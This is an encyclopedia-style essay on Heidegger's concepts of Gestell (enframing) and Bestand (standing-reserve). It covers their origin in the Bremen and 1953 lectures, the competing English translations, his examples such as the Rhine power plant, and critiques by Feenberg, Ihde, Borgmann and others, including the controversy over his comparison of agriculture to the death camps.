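# Heidegger's Gestell (enframing) and Bestand (standing-reserve)

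## The two German words, the lectures they come from and their translations

*Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing", is the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's (1889–1976) name for the essence of modern technology. He meant a demand that draws people into treating whatever they meet as stock to be ordered and used, so that a river counts as water pressure and a forest as future paper. *Bestand*, usually translated as "standing-reserve", is his word for things that appear as such stock. He presented both words in a 1949 lecture and reworked them in "The Question Concerning Technology", published in 1954 and among his most widely read post-war essays. Both are ordinary German words to which Heidegger gave new meanings, and translators still disagree about how to translate them into English.

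### Heidegger in 1949 and the texts

Heidegger made his name with *Being and Time* (1927). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Martin Heidegger*, Freiburg University elected him rector in April 1933, he joined the Nazi Party on 1 May, and he resigned the rectorship a year later but stayed in the party until the regime fell. Scholars still dispute what this, and his well-documented antisemitism, mean for his philosophy. After Germany's surrender, the French military government barred him from teaching. The encyclopedia dates the end of the ban to 1949, but Babich, in *Constellating Technology*, notes that the dates are disputed, since the magazine *Der Spiegel* still described him as banned in March 1950 and he did not teach at Freiburg again until 1951.

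Heidegger had no university audience when he spoke to the Club of Bremen on 1 December 1949. He gave four lectures that day under the title "Insight into That Which Is": "The Thing", "Das Gestell", "The Danger" and "The Turning". He repeated them unaltered at Bühlerhöhe, near Baden-Baden, on 25 and 26 March 1950, according to a prefatory note that William Lovitt translates in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1977). Guzzi (2016), in *Martin Heidegger, Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, cites the German editor's description of the Bremen lectures as Heidegger's first public emergence after the war.

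On 18 November 1953, in Munich, Heidegger delivered a much revised version under the title "The Question Concerning Technology". Guzzi notes that it draws on both "Das Gestell" and "The Danger". It was printed in 1954 in the collection *Vorträge und Aufsätze* (Lectures and Essays). Heidegger had already used the term Gestell as the title of the Bremen lecture, where he identifies it with "the essence of modern technology" (in the English version, *Positionality*). Some reference works say that he introduced the term in 1954 because the essay was printed that year. The Bremen text also has a notorious sentence likening mechanised agriculture to the death camps, and the 1953 text keeps the remark about agriculture without the comparison.

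The 1953 lecture appeared in English before the earlier Bremen lectures did. Lovitt's translation of it came out in 1977. The four Bremen lectures were first published together in German in 1994, in volume 79 of the collected works, and Andrew Mitchell's English translation followed in 2012. For 35 years, most English discussion of Gestell relied on the 1953 lecture and on Lovitt's translation of the term as "enframing".

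### Revealing and essence

Heidegger calls technology a way of revealing, and he calls Gestell its essence. He uses neither term in its usual sense.

Revealing (*Entbergen*) is how things come to show themselves to people as what they are. Dahlstrom's *Im-position* gives the example of someone in a car who correctly remarks that the car in front is turning left. The remark can be correct only because the other car has already shown itself, at that junction, to someone free to attend to it. A flash of sun in the eyes is enough to prevent this. Heidegger regards this prior showing as truth in a deeper sense than correctness, and he hears it in the Greek word for truth, *aletheia*, which he takes to mean unconcealment. The German verb is formed in the same way, from *bergen*, to shelter or conceal, and the prefix *ent-*, which reverses it. The speaker has a part in the showing, since there would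 be no remark without someone to notice, but she does not bring it about by deciding to. Heidegger relies on this point when he denies that technology is simply something people do.

Essence (*Wesen*) usually means what all instances of a kind have in common, such as what makes oaks, beeches and firs all trees. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger argues that Gestell is not an essence in this sense, because a steam turbine and a radio transmitter would then each be an example of Gestell, and they are not. He draws instead on an old verb, *wesen*, meaning to last or to dwell, which he still hears in German compounds for the running of a house or a state. In this older sense, the *Wesen* of a household is how it goes on, including who cooks, who pays and what has begun to fall apart since the eldest child left, rather than a definition that fits every household, such as people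 who share an address and a kitchen.

An essence of this sort has a history, so it may come to an end. Dahlstrom stresses this, and on his reading nothing about Gestell is timeless. He also draws on a note that Heidegger added in 1954 to another essay, "On the Essence of Truth". The note distinguishes what a thing is, what makes it possible, and the ground of that possibility. Modern technology is a way of forcing nature to give up its energy. It is possible because people carry it out, and they carry it out because something has already called on them to do so. Dahlstrom places Gestell at the third level, the ground.

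### Gestell and the verb *stellen*

In ordinary German, a *Gestell* is a rack or frame. Heidegger mentions a bookrack and a skeleton. Kisiel, in *How Heidegger Resolved the Tension between Technological Globalization and Indigenous Localization*, adds the frame of a pair of glasses, and Babich adds a sawhorse. Heidegger concedes that his own use of the word is strange, but defends it by pointing to Plato, who took *eidos*, the everyday Greek word for a thing's outward look, and used it for something that no eye can see. Compared with that, he says, his use of *Gestell* is "almost harmless".

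Heidegger often hyphenates the word as *Ge-stell* to bring out its parts. The prefix *Ge-* can indicate a collection, as in *Gebirge*, a mountain range, from *Berge*, mountains. Heidegger treats *Gemüt*, a person's disposition, similarly, as the gathering from which particular feelings unfold. The mountain example helps explain what he means by Gestell, which is not another machine, just as a range is not another mountain.

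In *Gestell*, the prefix *Ge-* gathers *stellen* (to put, place or set). Lovitt's notes to Heidegger list verbs formed from it: *bestellen* (to order, or to set in order), *vorstellen* (to represent), *herstellen* (to produce), *darstellen* (to present or exhibit), *sicherstellen* (to secure), *nachstellen* (to entrap) and *verstellen* (to block or disguise). *Stellen* itself also has a harsher use, for a soldier challenging or engaging someone.

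In the Bremen lecture, which Mitchell translates in *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures* (2012), Heidegger moves from mild uses of *stellen* ("to place") to harsh ones. A village carpenter produces a table, or a coffin. A peasant places his ox in position to drag tree trunks out of the forest. Men and women have to place themselves in a work service. One person "places" another by holding him and requiring him to account for himself. By the end of the passage *stellen* means "to challenge forth, to demand, to compel", and Heidegger applies *Gestellung*, the word for reporting for military duty, to coal and soil as well as to conscripts.

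The verb *bestellen* matters most to Heidegger's argument. It can mean tilling a field or ordering goods, so he can describe the change from peasant farming to the food industry as a shift in the verb's meaning, from looking after the soil to demanding a yield from it.

This wordplay proves little on its own. Heidegger wants *stellen* to recall an older and gentler placing, such as setting up a statue in a temple precinct, and he holds that this and the modern kind are fundamentally different yet "related in their essence". A shared German root is no evidence for that, so the etymology is better taken as a reminder of the claim than as support for it. English speakers, whose words for producing, representing and ordering share no such root, can fairly ask for other grounds, and Heidegger does offer a separate argument built on examples.

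### Bestand and Gegenstand

*Bestand* means stock, supply or inventory. It comes from *bestehen*, to last or persist, and Heidegger plays on the link in *Positionality*, where the standing-reserve "persists in requisitioning", meaning that it lasts only as long as somebody or something keeps ordering it. Unlike a stone, which lasts whether or not anyone has a use for it, stock lasts as stock by being available, and any unit can replace any other. Lovitt accordingly tells his readers that the word should suggest how easily things can be ordered and replaced, rather than their permanence.

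Heidegger contrasts *Bestand* with *Gegenstand*, the ordinary German word for "object", which literally means what stands over against someone. An object faces an observer and has some independence of her. Heidegger's example is an airliner on a runway. He grants that one can regard it as an object, but says this misses that it is there as something kept ready, in every one of its parts, to provide transport. *Four Seminars*, a record of his late teaching, makes the historical claim that an age of objects has given way to an age of what can be ordered, and that "strictly speaking, there are no longer objects". This is much stronger than the remark about the airliner, which allows that one can still regard it as an object.

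Lovitt translates Bestand as "standing-reserve", which preserves the *stand* that Bestand shares with Gegenstand ("object"). But "standing-reserve" also sounds like something held back for an emergency, which a warehouse's stock is not. Cerbone (2019), in *Heidegger on Technology*, suggests that "resource" may be clearer, and mentions Mark Wrathall's "stock", in the sense of goods on hand. "Stock" is closest to what a German shopkeeper would understand by Bestand. Neither "resource" nor "stock" lets an English reader hear the opposition to "object".

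### What the translations keep and lose

Heidegger's *Gestell* combines the everyday word for a rack or frame with the prefix *Ge-*, which suggests gathering, and the verb *stellen*, which means to place or to demand. No English word has all three meanings, so each translator has had to choose which to keep.

"Enframing" keeps some of the sense of a physical object, since a frame is similar to a rack. Lovitt hoped that the prefix *en-* would give the noun a verb's activity. In a note, he warned readers to hear a summons in the word and not to take it to mean "a framework of some sort". Readers need the warning because nothing in the English word suggests a summons, and Dahlstrom points out that it also loses the play on *stellen*. Kisiel outright rejects both "frame" and "enframing" as translations of Ge-stell, and says that translators who use them have taken them straight from the dictionary.

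Other writers prefer "the Framework", which is natural English and, with its article, names one definite thing. But a framework is static, and people can build or adopt one. Guzzi describes technology as having become "a viewpoint, or a framework", but a person can exchange one viewpoint for another, and Heidegger denies that anyone can step out of Gestell in that way.

Mitchell's "positionality" is based on the verb *stellen* (to place). In *The Fourfold*, his book on the late Heidegger, he rejects the picture of "some kind of framework or scaffolding thrown over the world". The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes this remark with approval and adds that the new word makes Gestell an active way of being. Dahlstrom objects that "positionality" loses the sense of a rack and already has a different meaning in anthropology and sociology. Babich suspects that a retranslator simply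 has to change something, which seems a little unfair to Mitchell. Forms of *stellen* appear in almost every sentence of the Bremen lecture, and "enframing" would hide the title word's connection to them. The ending *-ity* is a real weakness, though, because it makes Gestell sound like a condition rather than a demand.

Babich suggests "The Set-Up", to be spoken with a Brooklyn accent. It contains the verb "set" and has a hint of entrapment, which suits *nachstellen*, but it is slang. Dahlstrom proposes "im-position", which drops the sense of "rack" to stress that something bears down on people. Kisiel's "syn-thetic com-posit[ion]ing" is the most literal, with *syn-* and *com-* for the gathering and *posit* for the placing. He likes it partly because it fits the Global Positioning System and the ones and zeros of computer logic, which he calls posits and non-posits. But those associations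 come from the English word, and they make his application of Heidegger to the internet neater than the German would. His translation is also nearly unreadable, whereas Heidegger used a word that every German knew.

Two other translations stay close to the verb *stellen*. William Richardson uses "pos-ure" in his translation of Heidegger's interview with *Der Spiegel*, and *Vorsprung durch Technik?*, an article in the journal *ephemera*, gives "emplace" alongside "enframe". The French translator André Préau chose *arraisonnement*, the boarding and inspection of a ship. The word conveys the demand for an account and contains *raison*, reason, but it loses the senses of a rack and of placing. Some French readers use *dispositif*, an apparatus or arrangement, which restores the sense of placing but is closely associated with Michel Foucault.

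### One definition in several versions

The differences matter most where Heidegger defines his term. In Lovitt's version of the 1953 lecture, enframing means "the gathering together of that setting-upon which sets upon man" and challenges him to reveal the real as standing-reserve. In German, the noun, the "setting-upon", the "sets upon" and the "ordering" that completes the sentence all come from *stellen*. Lovitt's reader has to take it on trust that a word about frames means setting upon someone. Dahlstrom's version defines im-position as "the assembling of that positioning that positions, i.e., challenges, human beings". This restores the connection between noun and verb and emphasizes the people being positioned. A reader of "enframing" is likely to picture people in charge, putting frames around things.

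Small differences in wording also change the meaning. In Lovitt's translation of another sentence from the same lecture, Gestell gathers man "thither to order" things as standing-reserve. Hans Ruin's *Ge-stell* quotes a version in which it gathers man "with a view to ordering" them. The archaic "thither" gives only a direction, while "with a view to" suggests a purpose. It therefore brings back the idea of technology as a means to an end, when Heidegger is trying to find what underlies that idea.

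A later definition of Gestell has two English translations that can be checked against the German. In *Four Seminars*, positionality gathers every mode of "positing", and these modes "are imposed upon the human being". Kisiel translates the single German word *Stellen* as "placing, positioning, and positing", and writes that these modes "impose themselves". His version is more exact because the German verb is reflexive. "Are imposed" can make readers ask who does the imposing, perhaps engineers, owners or the state. Heidegger's grammar excludes such an agent, and in the next sentence of the seminar he denies that Gestell is a product of human machination at all.

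## Heidegger's argument, from the Rhine power plant to people on call

Most people would say that technology is a means to an end, or that it is something human beings do. Heidegger begins the 1953 lecture with these two answers, treats them as parts of a single definition, and calls it the instrumental definition. He thinks it is correct for a radar station as well as a weather vane. But he argues that a correct statement about a thing can still miss its essence, and that this definition also shapes what people do. If technology is a means, the only question left is how to handle it properly, and the more it seems to get out of control, the more urgently people want to master it. Heidegger asks what happens to this desire for mastery if technology is more than a means.

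### From the silver chalice to revealing

Heidegger keeps the definition and asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause. The end is a cause too, since it determines which means a person picks. Philosophers since Aristotle have counted four causes, and Heidegger illustrates them with a silver chalice: the silver, the shape, the sacrificial rite the chalice is for, and the silversmith.

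Heidegger thinks that for the Greeks the silversmith shares responsibility for the chalice with the other three causes, whereas a modern reader will take him for the real cause and the others for conditions he works under. Heidegger translates the Greek word for cause, *aition*, as that to which something else is indebted. The chalice owes its material to the silver, and its look to the form of a chalice rather than that of a brooch or a ring. It owes its bounds to the rite, which marks it out in advance as a vessel for consecration. The silversmith considers these three and gathers them together, and the chalice owes its first departure into appearance to him. Heidegger says that Aristotle had no notion of a cause that simply produces an effect.

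That last claim is doubtful, since Aristotle's *Physics* describes one kind of cause as the source from which a change begins, and gives a father and a maker as examples. But Heidegger needs only the point that the four causes together let something appear that was not there before. He calls this *poiesis*, or bringing-forth, a word he takes from Plato. He applies it to nature as well as to craft, to a blossom that opens by itself as well as to a chalice made by a smith. In both cases something comes out of concealment, so bringing-forth is a kind of revealing.

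Heidegger finds further support in the Greek word *techne*, from which "technology" comes. It covered the fine arts as well as the crafts, and until Plato's time it was linked with *episteme* as a word for knowing. A shipbuilder has to see the finished ship before it exists, and bring timber and shape together with that in view. Heidegger holds that this seeing matters more in *techne* than making or using tools, and he concludes that technology is "a way of revealing".

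Heidegger's steps show that revealing is a condition of technology, because nobody can make or use anything unless things have already shown themselves in some way. His conclusion that technology *is* a way of revealing follows only if, as he believes, the essence of a thing lies in what makes it possible.

### The Rhine, the windmill and the coal

Heidegger raises the objection that this account may suit a silversmith but not a power station. He answers that modern technology also reveals, but by challenging-forth, which demands that nature supply energy people can extract and store. His main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine.

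The plant makes the river supply water pressure. The pressure turns turbines, the turbines drive machines that generate current, and a network of cables carries the current away. Heidegger lists five steps in the modern kind of revealing: unlocking, transforming, storing, distributing and switching about. Most of them fit the plant, though he does not apply them to it himself. The dam unlocks the energy of the falling water, the turbines and generators transform it, the cables distribute it, and operators switch it about as demand moves from the factories to the towns in the evening. Storing fits least well, because a plant can hold back some water but very little current. Heidegger's example of storage is a heap of coal, which holds the sun's warmth until somebody calls for heat. Each step serves a further one, so somebody or something must keep the sequence in order, and Heidegger names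 regulating and securing as the main features of this revealing.

He then compares the plant with the old wooden bridge that had joined the banks for hundreds of years. Heidegger claims that the bridge was built into the Rhine, whereas the Rhine has been dammed up into the plant. He means that the bridge builders had to reckon with a river that was already there and left it as it was, while what the Rhine is now, "a water power supplier", depends on the power station. Read literally, the claim is plainly false, since the plant stands in the river just as the bridge did. He also contrasts "The Rhine" as a resource for the power works with "The Rhine" as the title of a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin (1770–1843), in which the young river is a demigod straining to be free. Heidegger asks his listeners to consider the two names side by side and judge from them how monstrous the change is.

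Heidegger considers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in the landscape. Perhaps it is, he replies, but only as something on call for a tour group that the vacation industry has sent to look at it. He is right that admiring a view doesn't prove it has escaped being standing-reserve, since a travel company can order scenery as a factory orders electricity. *Four Seminars* records a similar remark he made in 1969 about nature turning into a "greenspace". But he also says that the river is there "in no other way", and the example of the tour group can't establish that.

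Heidegger's smaller examples contrast older technology with new. A windmill uses the wind, but its sails turn only when the wind blows, and the miller does not unlock energy from the air to store it. A peasant entrusts seed to the forces of growth and watches over it. In a mining district, by contrast, the earth shows itself as a deposit of coal and ore, and farming has become a mechanised food industry. Heidegger extends the list from air, which has to yield nitrogen, to uranium, which has to yield atomic energy "either for destruction or for peaceful use". The earlier Bremen version of the list mentions only destruction.

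The airliner on the runway shows how little such a thing is by itself. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had defined a machine as an autonomous tool. Heidegger replies that a machine seen as standing-reserve has no autonomy, because it has its standing only from the orders it is there to fill. Babich gives a more everyday example. A hammer can drive nails, pull them out or break through a wall, but the charger from an old mobile phone is useless with a new one. Being one piece in a system also makes a thing easy to replace. In *Four Seminars*, Heidegger notes that people have come to think of repair as uneconomical, and that they change their clothes because the season's model has changed, long before the old ones wear out.

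In the Bremen lectures, Heidegger follows coal through a chain of ordering. The coal has to provide heat, the heat has to provide steam, and the steam drives the turbines that keep a factory running. The factory makes machines, the machines make tools, and the tools set more machines to work. The chain has no final product. Heidegger says it "runs out to nothing" and only enters into its own circuit. He adds that this ordering aims at what can be ordered, not at spoils or profit. This is hard to accept of any particular factory, because its owners would close it if it lost money for long enough. It is more plausible of the system as a whole, where each firm's product is another's supply and nobody has to say what the whole is for.

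### The forester and the radio listener

Heidegger next says that it is "Obviously, man" who carries out this challenging. But he argues that people could not treat nature this way unless something had already challenged them to do so. He therefore wonders whether they belong to the standing-reserve "even more originally than nature". As evidence he points to talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic, which describes people as a quantity to have available when needed.

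His fuller example is a forester who measures felled timber and, to all appearances, walks the same path through the wood as his grandfather did. The lumber industry now commands him, whether he knows it or not. The industry has to provide cellulose to meet the demand for paper, which goes to newspapers and illustrated magazines. These get the public to swallow what they print, so that a set configuration of opinion is available on demand. The example is strong because it holds even if the forester loves the wood as much as his grandfather did; the change lies in what his work leads to. Heidegger does say that "profit-making" commands the man, which seems to conflict with his denial at Bremen that ordering aims at profit. The two remarks are consistent only if profit is itself one more link in the chain, paying for next year's felling.

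In a passage Babich quotes from the Bremen lecture, Heidegger adds radio listeners to the readers at the end of this chain. He describes every listener who turns the dial as "locked in as a piece of the standing reserve", even if the listener thinks he is entirely free to switch the set on and off. Heidegger then imagines that all the radio receivers on earth suddenly disappear, and asks who could picture the boredom and emptiness that would follow. This thought experiment shows that listeners depend on radio, but not that they are stock, since people would be at least as lost if all the bread disappeared. Babich's comparison with Dallas Smythe, a Canadian media theorist who explained why commercial broadcasting is valuable to manufacturers, gives Heidegger a better argument. An advertiser who wants a hundred thousand listeners treats them as stock, because he does not care which hundred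 thousand they are.

Heidegger nevertheless says that people are never transformed into *mere* standing-reserve, precisely because they are challenged "more originally" than nature. Coal is only ordered, whereas a person responds to a demand by ordering something else, and so takes part in revealing things as standing-reserve. Yet when he later discusses the danger of enframing, he says that man is on "the very brink of a precipitous fall", at the point where he will himself have to be taken as standing-reserve.

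These apparently inconsistent statements can be reconciled by distinguishing what people are from what they count as. There can be no standing-reserve unless things show up as stock to someone, and that person cannot be only stock. An employer, a clinic or a broadcaster can still count her as stock, and she can see herself the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can thus describe Bestand as the character of entities "including us humans" without contradicting the lecture. The brink is the point at which people take themselves for stock and no longer notice that they also do the ordering.

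Heidegger warns that people may surrender their "free essence", but soon afterwards he calls their belonging to revealing "indestructible". The reading just given does not fully resolve this tension. On this reading, people still belong to revealing even when they lose sight of it, so the fall, however bad, is a mistake about themselves. That is milder than the image of the precipice suggests.

### Why Gestell is neither a machine nor a human product

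Pistons, rods and chassis belong to technology, and so does assembling them. According to Heidegger, this work only responds to Gestell and never brings it about. He accepts that Gestell involves human activity but denies that it happens "decisively through man." He compares this with Plato's role in how reality has shown itself. Since Plato's time, he claims, it has done so in the light of Ideas, the unchanging forms that particular things resemble, but Plato did not cause this. Plato responded to something that already addressed him. At Bremen, Heidegger granted that ordering inevitably looks like human exploitation, but he called this appearance an illusion.

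He has a fair point against anyone who imagines that an inventor or a ruling class planned the whole development, since nobody decided that rivers should count as sources of pressure. But languages and market prices also have no designer, and they come about entirely through what people do. Heidegger's argument leaves open the possibility that Gestell is an unplanned human product of this kind. He needs to exclude that possibility because, in the third Bremen lecture, he identifies Gestell, for the present epoch, with "the being of beings itself".

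Heidegger denies that technology is applied physics, although he accepts that mathematical physics began in the seventeenth century and powered machinery spread only in the second half of the eighteenth. He calls early physics a "herald" of Gestell because, even as pure theory, it set nature up as a system of forces that can be calculated in advance. Physicists then designed experiments to find out whether and how nature would appear as such a system. *Insight Into That Which Is* applies this argument to matter. A physicist defines matter by inertia, its resistance to a change of motion, and therefore by how much force somebody would have to apply to change that motion. Nature in this description is already a store of energy and material, so Heidegger concludes that modern science is an application of the essence of technology.

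This explains why engineers found physics so easy to use. It also makes the thesis hard to test, since no date could count against it. Calculating something is also different from wanting a yield from it. Isaac Newton's laws allowed Edmond Halley to predict the return of a comet, though neither man had any use for the comet. Heidegger would presumably answer that the prediction still required the comet to appear on schedule. That answer preserves his claim that physics is a herald of enframing, but it stretches "ordering" to cover any successful prediction.

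### The two forms of the danger

Heidegger calls Gestell a *Geschick*, which Lovitt translates as "destining". A destining is a sending that starts people on one way of revealing rather than another. Bringing-forth is also a destining. Heidegger thinks every destining is dangerous because people may misread what it shows them. For example, when they see everything as cause and effect, even God can sink to the level of a cause, and theologians may come to see him that way too. Heidegger considers Gestell the supreme danger in two ways.

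One danger concerns people's relation to themselves. Even as they come close to counting as stock, they pose as lords of the earth and come to think that whatever they meet is their own construction. It then seems that man everywhere meets only himself, an observation Heidegger credits to the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Heidegger replies that man today meets himself nowhere, since he fails to notice that anything has made a claim on him. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, centres the whole critique on the claim that modern technology keeps human beings from encountering their own essence and living in the light of it.

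The other form of the danger concerns everything else. Gestell drives out other ways of revealing, above all bringing-forth, and hides the fact that it is itself a way of revealing. Someone wholly inside it thinks that to see a forest as timber is simply to see it correctly. Hubert Dreyfus, whose reading the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, looks for this danger in ordinary life. He argues that a culture devoted to flexibility and efficiency for their own sake pushes inefficient practices to the margins or remakes them, so that friendship turns into networking. He thinks the loss is serious because a new understanding of things could have grown from those practices. Mark Wrathall, in the same survey, thinks the danger is that everything becomes an option people can take up and drop without commitment. His account is recognisable, but choice hardly figures in the 1953 lecture,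 and Dreyfus stays closer to Heidegger's fear that one way of revealing will crowd out all the others.

Neither form of the danger has to do with accidents or weapons. Heidegger says that the threat does not come in the first instance from lethal machines, and that "what is dangerous is not technology", so his worry would apply even to a perfectly safe power station.

### The saving power, art and "only a god"

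At this point Heidegger quotes two lines by Hölderlin: "But where danger is, grows / The saving power also." He introduces the thought with an "if", and he also relies on a word of Goethe's that combines the German for "enduring" with the German for "granting". Neither the verse nor the word proves the claim, but the lecture also contains an argument that doesn't depend on them. Gestell is a way of revealing, and people cannot make a way of revealing for themselves. They receive it, and it can occur only if they do. Anyone who recognises Gestell as *one* way in which things show themselves has therefore noticed two things that it hides, namely that there can be other ways and that people have a part in all of them. Their part is to keep watch over unconcealment, which Heidegger calls their highest dignity. The saving power therefore lies in seeing properly what the danger is, not in a second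 force that puts an end to technology.

Heidegger turns to art because the Greeks called it *techne* too. A temple statue and a turbine are both products of skill, and both reveal things. Art is therefore close enough to technology to confront it, but different enough to reveal things in another way. He complains that people now enjoy art aesthetically, as one sector of culture among others, whereas for the Greeks it made the gods present. He says "no one can tell" whether art can do anything comparable again. In the meantime, he suggests, people may foster the saving power "here and now and in little things".

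Heidegger denies that this is fatalism. A destining is "never a fate that compels", and he contrasts the person who listens (*Hörender*) with the one who merely obeys (*Höriger*). He thinks people who push on blindly with technology and people who curse it as the devil's work are unfree in the same way. But he also says that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and that human achievement alone can never banish it.

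Heidegger was blunter in a September 1966 interview with *Der Spiegel*, which the magazine agreed to hold until after his death and published in May 1976. He said that people cannot master the essence of technology by themselves, and that "only a god" could still save us. All people can do, he said, is use thinking and poetry to prepare a readiness for the god's appearance or absence. When pressed, he again denied that the situation was an inescapable fate, and said that thinking could help people reach an adequate relation to the essence of technology. He added that National Socialism had moved in that direction, but that its leaders were too poor at thinking to get there. That remark makes it hard to treat "an adequate relation" as a harmless phrase, and Heidegger gave readers little help in telling a good relation from a bad one.

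Heidegger's denial of fatalism holds in a narrow sense. He thinks no plan can change the future in the way required, because planning is itself part of enframing, but he does not think the future is fixed. He came closest to a concrete case in a 1973 seminar, recorded in *Four Seminars*, where the question was whether people who understand themselves as producers could *produce* a way out. They would have to give up being producers, which would mean renouncing progress and accepting a general limit on consumption and production. For example, tourism would no longer be possible and people would stay at home, though Heidegger asked whether anyone still had a home to stay in.

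## Objections to the idea of one essence, and the replies

Heidegger gives the same account of a power station, an airliner, a food factory and the magazine trade. The later philosophers of technology Andrew Feenberg, Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek think a single account of so many things leaves out most of what matters about each. Others doubt his historical claims, or suspect that what he calls Gestell is really capitalism.

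### Whether one essence hides the differences

In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg accepts Heidegger's view that technology is never a neutral tool, but objects that Heidegger gives no help in choosing between one technology and another. According to Feenberg, Heidegger writes so abstractly that he "literally cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs". Feenberg asks whether Gestell is only an attitude or whether engineers build it into devices. If it is an attitude, people could gain a free relation to technology while leaving every dam and factory as it is, and Feenberg thinks a generation of environmental action has refuted that. If it is in the devices, Heidegger ought to be able to say which designs would be better. Heidegger's remarks about storing up nature's power suggest a preference for technologies that do less of it, but he never draws that conclusion.

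Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, replies that Feenberg mistakes the kind of essence Heidegger means. Feenberg takes Heidegger to say that modern technology is fixed in an "eternal essence". Thomson points to the verbal sense of *Wesen*, in which an essence has a history, and suggests that this puts Heidegger closer to constructivists, who hold that societies shape their technologies, than to essentialists.

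That answers the objection to the word "eternal". But Feenberg objects to the essence being the same everywhere, and it can be so while it lasts even if it has a beginning and an end. In *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, a review of Thomson's later book, Dahlstrom notes that Thomson concedes that the essence is one-dimensional but considers this harmless. Dahlstrom himself suspects that Heidegger's thinking may not be concrete enough for Feenberg's purposes.

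Thomson finds a criterion for choosing between devices in Heidegger's *Gelassenheit* (releasement), using devices while remaining able to let go of them. His example is the Amish, who may live with a new device for years before deciding whether it suits their community. They have accepted electric barbecues and refused cars, and they leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls don't interrupt company. Thomson admits in a note that pacemakers and hearing aids are counterexamples. The criterion also applies more to how people use devices than to how devices are designed, so a town could not use it to choose which of two power stations to build. In *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*, Feenberg replies that Thomson concedes the flaws in Heidegger's verdicts on particular technologies but wrongly separates them from Heidegger's account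 of being, which Feenberg thinks produced them.

Ihde, an American philosopher, founded postphenomenology, the study of how particular devices shape people's experience. He dedicated a book to Heidegger's memory in 1979 but later regretted it. Ginev (2011), in *Heidegger's Technologies*, quotes one of his reasons, that for Heidegger "every technology ended up with exactly the same output or analysis". Ihde's favourite counterexample is the musical instrument. A violin stores no energy, and a player who knows her own violin will not accept just any replacement. Ihde also argues that what a device is depends on how people use it. In New Guinea, for example, local people took sardine cans that gold prospectors had left behind and wore them as headgear.

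Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher who works in the same tradition, argues that Heidegger's method is mistaken. Heidegger looks for what makes technology possible, finds a controlling way of thinking, and then treats what is true of that way of thinking as true of technology itself. But people may be able to do much else with a device that came out of a wish for control. The term "standing-reserve" describes very little of what happens in Verbeek's best-known case, the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which turns the foetus into a possible patient and its parents into people with a decision to make.

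Ginev doubts that anyone can refute Heidegger by listing technologies that do not fit his account, because Heidegger's question concerns the history of being, not what technologies have in common. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Empirical Turn*, go further and conclude that studying technologies case by case itself belongs to Gestell, though researchers who do so do not realize it. A researcher who studies how an axe or a thermometer mediates between a person and the world takes the person, the device and the relation between them as items to describe, and does not ask how they came to be accessible to her in that way.

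On this reply, even a careful description of a headdress counts as enframing. It is then hard to think of a description that would not, and Heidegger's own pages on the silver chalice seem to count too. In a Lithuanian master's thesis, *Tiesos prigimties problema Heideggerio technikos filosofijoje*, Skarulskis (2020) discusses the related objection that nobody could detect Gestell if it were total, and answers that Heidegger never offered a closed and consistent system. That may be true, but if people can sometimes see past Gestell, then it has exceptions, and Ihde's violin may be one.

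Heidegger sometimes says that everything now shows up as stock, and a single violinist who does not see her violin that way is enough to refute this. He also says that Gestell drives out other ways of revealing. This second claim describes a tendency, so evidence can bear on it. One could study whether people repair things or replace them, or whether they have begun to talk about friends and family in the vocabulary of personnel management. These findings would not prove how things appear to anyone, but interviews and careful description can come fairly close. Heidegger himself relies on such description when he writes about the forester.

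### Borgmann's devices

Albert Borgmann (1937–2023) kept Heidegger's idea of a single pattern but made it specific enough to apply to one device at a time. In *The Difference Between Things and Devices* (1984), he compares a wood stove with central heating. In Montana a hundred years earlier, a family that wanted warmth had to fell trees, split and stack the logs and light a fire every morning. Some rooms stayed cold, and the house might burn down. But the stove also gave the household a centre and each member a task.

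Central heating supplies only warmth. Borgmann calls the warmth a commodity and the equipment that provides it machinery, and he calls a good "available" when it is instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy. A device is whatever makes a commodity available in this sense. Its machinery can change completely without confusing anyone about what the device is for, as when quartz replaced the spring in a watch. The machinery also tends to shrink out of sight as the commodity becomes more prominent.

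Unlike Heidegger, Borgmann reaches different conclusions about different objects. A guitar and a streaming service both supply music, but only the guitar requires skill. Borgmann also thinks people can reform technology, and he doesn't want to bring back every burden it has removed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* describes his contrast between bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, and good ones, such as cooking a meal for friends.

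In Borgmann's account of the stove, however, the mother builds the fire, and she might have welcomed a thermostat. Borgmann grants that people often found such tasks burdensome, but his test only detects lost engagement, and we still have to judge whether that engagement was worth having. Dreyfus and Spinosa, in *Highway bridges and feasts* (1997), find Heidegger more generous towards technology than Borgmann, because he can affirm an autobahn bridge alongside a footbridge. He can affirm both, but this is hard to reconcile with his statement that the Rhine is now there "in no other way" than as something on call.

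### Agriculture and the extermination camps

The objection that Heidegger erases differences is most serious when applied to one sentence in his Bremen lecture on Gestell. He calls mechanised agriculture "in essence the same" as the "production of corpses" in extermination camps and their gas chambers, as starving countries by blockade, and as producing hydrogen bombs.

In the letters pages of *The New York Review of Books*, a reader, Bruce Heinly, pointed out that Heidegger had spoken this sentence in public and that the collected works print it intact. The historian Peter Gordon replied that it is missing from the version Heidegger published in 1954, that nobody has established why, and that the original lecture came out only long after his death. The cut could reflect second thoughts, prudence or ordinary revision, and it would take a letter or an annotated draft to settle which.

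Gordon mainly objects that Heidegger's wording leaves out the killers. Heidegger never says "murder", and "production of corpses" suggests a machine running by itself. Gordon also calls the comparison of industrial farming to the camps morally obtuse, since industrial farming keeps alive millions of people who would otherwise starve. In *Industrial agriculture and concentration camps or the will and evil*, Vadén (2014) says the genocide disappears here like a drop in the sea of the West's forgetting of being. He also thinks the passage sums up Heidegger's view of technology well, so one can't dismiss it as a slip.

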